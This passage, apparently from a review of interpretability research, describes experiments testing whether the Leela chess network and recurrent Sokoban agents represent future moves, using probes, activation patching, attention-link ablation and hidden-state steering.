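The team also found 22 heads whose connections follow the way a knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after a later move. To test this, they took puzzles with lines of more than three moves and cut the connections that carry information out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move. If a rook lands on h4, they cut the rook heads' connections from h4 to every square except the one the rook comes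 from. The network can then still process the move itself, but not its consequences.

This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the connections in heads for other pieces, or those from a random square, had little effect. This result is the study's most direct evidence of look-ahead, because the network's choice depends on information that rook heads carry from a square where no rook stands yet.

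### The move probe

The connection between the two landing squares also suggested a design for a probe:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y$ is the hidden state of square y. The probe scores pairs of squares as an attention head does, using the same bilinear form as Sion's probe plus a learned constant c. The softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. Another probe of this kind then predicts which square the piece comes from.

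After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct landing square in 92% of test puzzles. On an untrained copy of the network it reached only 15%, so the probe's accuracy depends at least partly on what the network learned in training.

### How far the result reaches

The puzzles were deliberately chosen to be unusual. They make up 2.5% of the original collection, and Leela solves all of them, so the 92% figure doesn't estimate how often the network encodes its later moves in chess generally. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. The small network's failure also doesn't prove that the puzzles require look-ahead, since Leela has 280 times as many parameters and can store far more patterns.

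In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered collection, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were generally weaker when the two squares differed. The result reversed for head 12 in layer 12, where cutting the link between the third move and the first did less damage than cutting the other connections. This head may be specialized for sacrifices.

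The probe also receives the landing square of the first move, which helps it. This is fair if the baseline receives the same information, as it does in the gain $G_k$. But the only baseline here is the untrained network. A separate model trained to predict the third move from the board and the first move would be a stricter baseline.

How well such a model would do depends on how hard the third moves are to find, and accounts of the filter differ. Jenner and colleagues write that the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%. If so, the small network had trouble finding the third move even when shown the board on which the solver has to play it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which both built on the team's code, describe a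 5% limit on the first move only. If that is right, many third moves may be easy to find once the first is known.

### A move or a board

Even a perfect score at predicting future moves would not show that the network encodes future boards, because a network can encode one without the other, as with future words. To test for future boards, a probe would have to predict, for example, whether a certain pawn will still be on its square after the opponent's reply.

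Any representation of the board after two moves has to include the opponent's reply. But when the reply had a landing square of its own, patching that square had no unusual effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the solver's first move worse. Cruz found that probes can decode the opponent's moves quite accurately, but patching again showed no significant direct effect. The network therefore contains information about the replies, but it is unclear how the network uses that information.

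Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report evidence that is somewhat closer to a representation of the future board in a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with sparse features, as researchers have done with language models. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4, the features that contributed to the knight move included one for the h-pawn's control of g6 and a group for a rook attack from h4. A feature in the last layer passed information about the attack to the g6 square.

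The rook gives mate only because the pawn has left the h-file to capture the knight, so a network that combines these features has the main information needed to represent the later board. But each piece of that information is also a fact about the present board, where the pawn can capture on g6 and the rook can reach h4. A single position can't show whether the network combines these facts into a representation of the new arrangement of pieces.

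### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz extended the experiments to later moves. To compare similar puzzles, Cruz gave each one a code with one digit per move, using the same digit for moves that land on the same square. The example with the knight on g6 has the code 112 because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one.

Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most groups of five-move puzzles. The effect was strong for the code 11223, where the opponent's second reply lands on the same square as the move before it. It was moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233, where the solver's last move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Third moves showed the same pattern, with the strongest effect for 112 and the weakest for 122. Cruz infers that the network handles third and fifth moves in similar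 ways. In some groups, head 12 in layer 12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square.

Cruz concludes that the network considers up to seven moves, through the solver's fourth turn. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle. Cruz also tested whether the network weighs alternative lines, using positions with two serious candidate moves. Each candidate had to lead to a predictable reply and third move, and all four of the solver's moves had to land on different squares. About 600 of 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the two lines compete. The effects were smaller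 than in single-line puzzles, and the groups shown contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

In Cruz's experiment, interfering with the later part of one line shifts the choice between the two lines, whereas Sion's test of unchosen paths tested whether a probe could read the rejected route. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the newer network's top two moves and found that, on average, only 7% of the combined set appeared in both lists. This suggests that the network evaluates candidates largely separately.

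Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned, for example, that a knight check on g6 is good when the h-pawn has to capture and a rook can reach the h-file. Applying this pattern would also require moving information from h4 to g6, so patching h4 or cutting the link would do damage either way. The network reuses one head for third, fifth and sometimes seventh moves, which is evidence against a separate pattern for every situation. But the effects depend heavily on which landing squares coincide, and another head takes a larger role in lines without checkmate, so the network doesn't seem to use one general procedure either.

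### Forgotten puzzles

Leela also fails some puzzles after apparently finding the answer. In a paper revised in November 2026, Sandmann and colleagues read out a provisional choice of move after each layer. They used a technique known as the logit lens, removing what all later layers would add and passing the result to the policy output. The provisional choices make sense as chess moves and improve with depth. In a tournament, the network was rated 1082 when stopped after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 (the next to last), and 2268 when run in full.

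In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The team used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. In every forgotten puzzle, the network finds the rest of the line once it is given the first move. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network's final choice is a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

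Look-ahead still operates in these positions. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Cutting the single link in head 12 of layer 12 again lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe also remained fairly accurate, although it received the landing square of the correct first move rather than that of the move Leela chose.

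| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Solution's median probability after the next-to-last layer | 26% | 47% |
| Solution's median probability in the final output | 16% | 80% |
| Solution's average share of the training target | 93% | 95% |
| Predicted chance of winning, before the first move | 22% | 63% |
| Predicted chance of winning, after the winning move | 76% | 89% |

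Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each puzzle to get the training targets. The search put nearly all its weight on the solution, so the training objective would have penalized the network's mistake. They think such positions probably never occurred in training.

The chances of winning come from another output of the same network, which predicts the game's result. It gives the forgotten puzzles only a 22% chance of a win, so the winning line has little influence on this output too. We would expect a higher figure if the network had fully worked out the winning position. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the estimate is consistent with the moves the network would play, most of which don't win.

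An intermediate layer can also find the right move by luck. The early and middle layers favor attacking moves, and more than three quarters of the solutions to forgotten puzzles give check. The team therefore tested how often a provisional solution depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the winning move ranked first after the next-to-last layer. Cutting the link in head 12 of layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other connections. Also cutting the matching link in a head of the next layer raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These two figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes, but many provisional solutions may still depend little on look-ahead.

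### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the winning move. They measured this preference with the king-safety and threat formulas from an old version of Stockfish, another chess program. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Such moves are sensible in ordinary games but often wrong in puzzles, where the winning move tends to be a sacrifice.

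To test the idea, researchers calculated which direction in the hidden states changes the preference most. They then shifted every square's hidden state after layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Shifts in random directions helped much less. With the same settings, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose them.

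A simple push toward aggression is often enough to make the network play the winning move. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that look-ahead produced every recovered move. The same push solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no provisional solution to restore. In many puzzles, the push will favor the right move simply because that move is aggressive.

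The team checked how far this explains the result. Three of their four safety measures worked better than one would predict from how well they single out captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. A more direct test would be to cut the links from the third move's square while steering. If look-ahead produced the recovered solutions, many of them should disappear again.

Lin and colleagues examined a similar case in the newer network. In one position, a queen capture gives immediate checkmate, but the network assigned it a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing a single feature that detects the player's own pawn on g2 raised the queen capture's probability to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defense.

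However, caution usually helps. If the policy output were computed from the next-to-last layer instead of the last, its top choice would be right in only 77% of the puzzles that Leela now solves. In normal play, search also corrects most of the mistakes. The complete program finds the winning move in 92% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 128 positions, and in 99% when it searches 2,048.

### When a represented future doesn't decide the move

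Forgotten puzzles show that a represented future can influence a choice without deciding it. Interfering with the third move's square lowers the probability of the winning move whether or not Leela plays it, so by that measure the network uses the information in both cases. In a forgotten puzzle, though, another move already has a higher probability than the winning move, so lowering the winning move's probability further doesn't change which move Leela plays. Experiments on look-ahead should therefore report how often an intervention changes the chosen action, as well as how far it shifts the probabilities.

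The results also show a drawback of studying only successes. Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails, and Sion's analysis left out the worlds where Gemma chose wrongly, which makes the remaining cases easier to interpret. But in thousands of the puzzles that Leela fails, patching and probes still detect the winning line, so a wrong action is weak evidence that a model has not represented the right future.

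## Plans in a Sokoban agent

The chess experiments damaged a line of play that the network had found. A stronger test is to write a different plan into a network and see whether the network follows it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They decoded the routes the agent planned to walk and the routes it planned to push boxes along. When they edited its hidden states to favor longer routes, the agent usually took them.

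### The game and the network

A Sokoban level in this experiment is an 8-by-8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Nothing in the game is random and the agent sees the whole board, so the input-only and current-state baselines are the same, as in chess.

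The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they lead to more reward. It lost a little reward at every step, gained some for each box on a target, and much more for finishing the level. It is model-free, meaning no part of it was built or trained to predict the next board. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

Its network is a DRC, a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, so it carries its hidden states from one step to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using mainly the numbers for that square and its eight neighbors, plus a summary of the whole board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

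### Two maps of the future

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent with this design would plan square by square. They therefore defined two labels for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter it again in this level.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which a box will next leave the square, or "never".

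Suppose a level has only five squares in a row, with the agent on a, a box on c and a target on e. The agent walks right three times, pushing the box on its second and third moves. Before the first move, the labels are:

| Square | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents now | agent | empty | box | empty | target |
| Agent will next enter from | never | left | left | left | never |
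| Box will next leave toward | never | never | right | right | never |

Once the agent has stepped onto b, the label for b changes to "never". The labels cover the rest of the level, with no fixed horizon, and don't record when anything will happen.

The main probe is linear and takes as input only the 32 numbers for one square at one layer. It has 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible answers. A larger version takes the numbers for a 3 by 3 patch of squares. The baseline probes receive the contents of the same squares on the board. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could get most of them right by always giving that answer. The team therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over the five labels. Always answering "never" would score less than 0.2.

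| What the probe received | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers. These probes can't have computed the routes themselves, because a weighted sum of 32 numbers can't find a path around walls, so the numbers for an empty square must already reflect boxes and targets elsewhere on the board.

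The baseline is much weaker than the gap suggests, though, because almost nothing about a square's future can be predicted from knowing only that it is empty. The baseline score doubles when the probe's input includes the neighboring squares. A stricter comparison would train a separate network to predict the labels from the whole board. The team didn't do this, so the scores show that the agent has made its routes easy to read, but not how hard those routes were to predict from the board.

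The team also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of actions. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes, with 10,240 parameters, beat the baseline only slightly. The agent's plan is therefore easier to read as a map than as an ordered list of actions.

### How routes form and disappear

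Decoding the labels after every tick shows how a plan develops. Routes often start as single arrows beside a box or a target, then grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they join in the middle. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. Several routes can grow during the same tick.

Some routes disappear from the plan in later ticks. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have had to turn right in the corridor, but it would have blocked the agent from reaching its left side to push it. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. By the fifth tick, the lower box had a route to a different target.

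Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. Their examples come from levels they built by hand and selected to show each pattern, so we can't tell from these examples how common the patterns are. They also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the route moved in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent's plan changed in three of five examples.

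Another experiment measured how many extra steps the agent needed before its first move in corridors of different lengths. Each level has a corridor with a target at its entrance and a box beside that target, plus another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The team gave the agent extra ticks by making it stand still for up to five steps before it moved. With corridors of two squares, it solved at least half of the levels without any extra steps, but with corridors of fourteen squares it needed three extra steps to solve that many. This is as expected if a route has to be built backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

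### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the agent uses these maps, Bush and colleagues edited them. The probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each label k. They added it to the hidden state g of a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The experiment used 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long path. Rotating and reflecting these levels produced 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent took the short path.

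At every step, the team added the vector for "never" to all squares on the short route. They also added one direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team used random vectors of about the same size.

| Layer edited | Long path, probe vectors | Long path, random vectors | Long box route, probe vectors | Long box route, random vectors |
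|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits worked far more often than the control. In the examples shown, the team marked only the first square of a new route, but the network filled in the rest, and after four steps the probes decoded the whole route.

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often at some layers, and their success varied widely between sets, so almost any disturbance on the short path may sometimes divert the agent. The vector for "never" is also ambiguous. Walls always have that label, because neither the agent nor a box can stand on one, so adding the vector may partly make the network represent the short path as walled off. That would change its representation of the current board rather than its plan. When the team left this vector out, success fell sharply for the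 agent's path but much less for box routes, which makes the box results clearer evidence.

The most informative edit was made on another set of 200 corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. The team added a direction vector to the target at the corridor's entrance, as if the agent were going to walk over that square later. At the second layer, this edit often made the agent push the first box out of the way and solve the level. Changing what the network represented about a later step therefore changed its present move. The Blocksworld experiments lacked this test of look-ahead.

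### The benefit of extra computation

Guez and colleagues had already found that DRC agents solve more levels when they have to wait before moving. Bush and colleagues tested whether this ability appears at the same time in training as the maps. They saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each version. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each version solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. Versions whose maps were easier for the probes to read gained more from waiting. The correlation was strong, but many things improve early in training, so it is weaker evidence than the edits. The decoded plans also became more accurate while the agent waited, which gives the link some further support.

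Trained agents sometimes take extra steps that give them time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent for 2 billion steps and noticed that it often walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a loop, the decoded box plan had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same point in other levels. The plan then improved by about 0.010 per step, compared with 0.006 outside loops. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops.

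### How far ahead the plan reaches

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the hand-built levels in the other study are too easy because most don't require long-term planning. They trained similar probes on a set of hard levels and reached F1 scores of 0.86 for box directions and 0.72 for the agent's own directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of the agent's eventual box moves fifty steps in advance.

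The fifty-step horizon isn't directly comparable with the few moves in the chess experiments, because the label for a square stays the same until a box leaves it. The probe therefore doesn't have to distinguish a push five steps away from one fifty steps away. The 90% also covers only moves that took place, so it ignores pushes that the probe predicted but that never happened. The team reports no baseline for this distance, and some moves can be predicted just by looking at the board. In a narrow corridor, for example, a box can only go one way.

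The causal effects were weaker on hard levels too. The team edited the hidden state at the current square to make a box or the agent move in another direction. The box edit worked in 49.3% of cases and the agent edit in 7.1%. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a place it could never leave. When the team tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping a box, the rates rose to 82.5% for the box and 20.7% for the agent. If the team stopped editing after imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

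### Path channels

Researchers have since worked out much of this second network's mechanism. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and a channel is the grid of values that one of these numbers takes across all the squares. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that a box will move right from that square.

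Of the network's 96 channels, 59 were classed as path channels, which describe the routes of boxes, of the agent, or of both. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Some path channels mostly describe moves in the next 10 steps, and others mostly describe moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as one box passing to the right now and another going down later.

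Editing the channels directly also steered the agent better than editing along the probes' directions. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own movements, but only from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, which is within the margins of error. The team attributes the improvement to the probes also relying on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The routes grow through kernels, the small grids of weights that connect neighboring squares:

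1. Weights from the input mark the first squares of a route beside boxes and targets.
2. A kernel for "right" passes activity in the "box right" channel one square to the right. Another passes it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels connect different directions and produce turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. These stop a route and spread back along it, so it fades and an alternative can take over.
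4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The third step explains the disappearing routes. To test this, the team looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half of its activity right after a neighboring square had become negative, and then made the negative value positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values have other uses there, such as in the competition between directions.

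The mechanism also predicts that the network can choose a longer route by mistake. The network has no separate measure of a route's length, and normally chooses short routes only because they connect sooner. The team started it with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each missing its last two squares, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

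Knowing the mechanism also made a repair possible. On large zigzag levels, the activity faded before a route was complete, and the network failed on boards more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide.

Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and kernels. The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. The meaning of 21 channels is also unclear. The 2024 paper found no sign that the network compares several plans by their value. Whether the competition between routes counts as such a comparison depends partly on the definition of comparing plans.

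The bidirectional search is also not easy to discover independently. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network but not the published results. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 findings, but they did not find the bidirectional search.

### Intended pushes or predicted effects

Editing the maps changes what the agent does, so the agent clearly uses the information in them. But both maps describe the agent's own future behavior, so its planned actions could also explain the probe results, as they could for the robot models. A box in Sokoban moves only when the agent pushes it, so "a box will leave c to the right" means the same as "the agent will enter c from the left while a box is there". Every box label therefore follows from the current board, the full list of the agent's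 future moves and the rules of the game. Neither team compared its probes with a predictor given the board and those moves.

Several findings suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then derives the agent's moves from them. Box directions are easier to read than the agent's directions, and editing them has more effect on hard levels. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, so that nothing could push the boxes, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. In the second network, the order is visible directly in the weights. The channel for the agent moving down copies the channel for a box moving down, shifted one square up, to where the agent has to stand.

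The kernels also encode part of how the environment responds to the agent's moves, including that a box pushed right moves one square to the right unless a wall blocks it. In the five-square example, square d is empty now, so the label "right" on it makes sense only if a box will be there later. A decoded route therefore implies a series of future box positions. Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels part of a learned transition model, which seems fair for single boxes.

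A set of routes isn't enough to determine what the board will look like in 20 steps, which also depends on which box moves first and how long the agent walks between pushes. The short-term and long-term channels give only a rough idea of timing, and the probes for the agent's action at a given step did poorly. Nobody has tested whether a probe can predict which squares will hold boxes k steps later better than a predictor given the current board and the decoded routes.

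An environment in which other things move by themselves would more clearly separate the agent's planned moves from the environment's response to them. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Using probes, they could partly predict which squares the agent would enter in the next 16 steps, but they didn't look for the ghosts' future positions, which depend on the agent's moves but aren't chosen by the agent. If a linear probe on the hidden states could locate the ghosts several steps ahead better than a linear predictor given the maze and the agent's actual next moves, the network would have computed how its environment responds.
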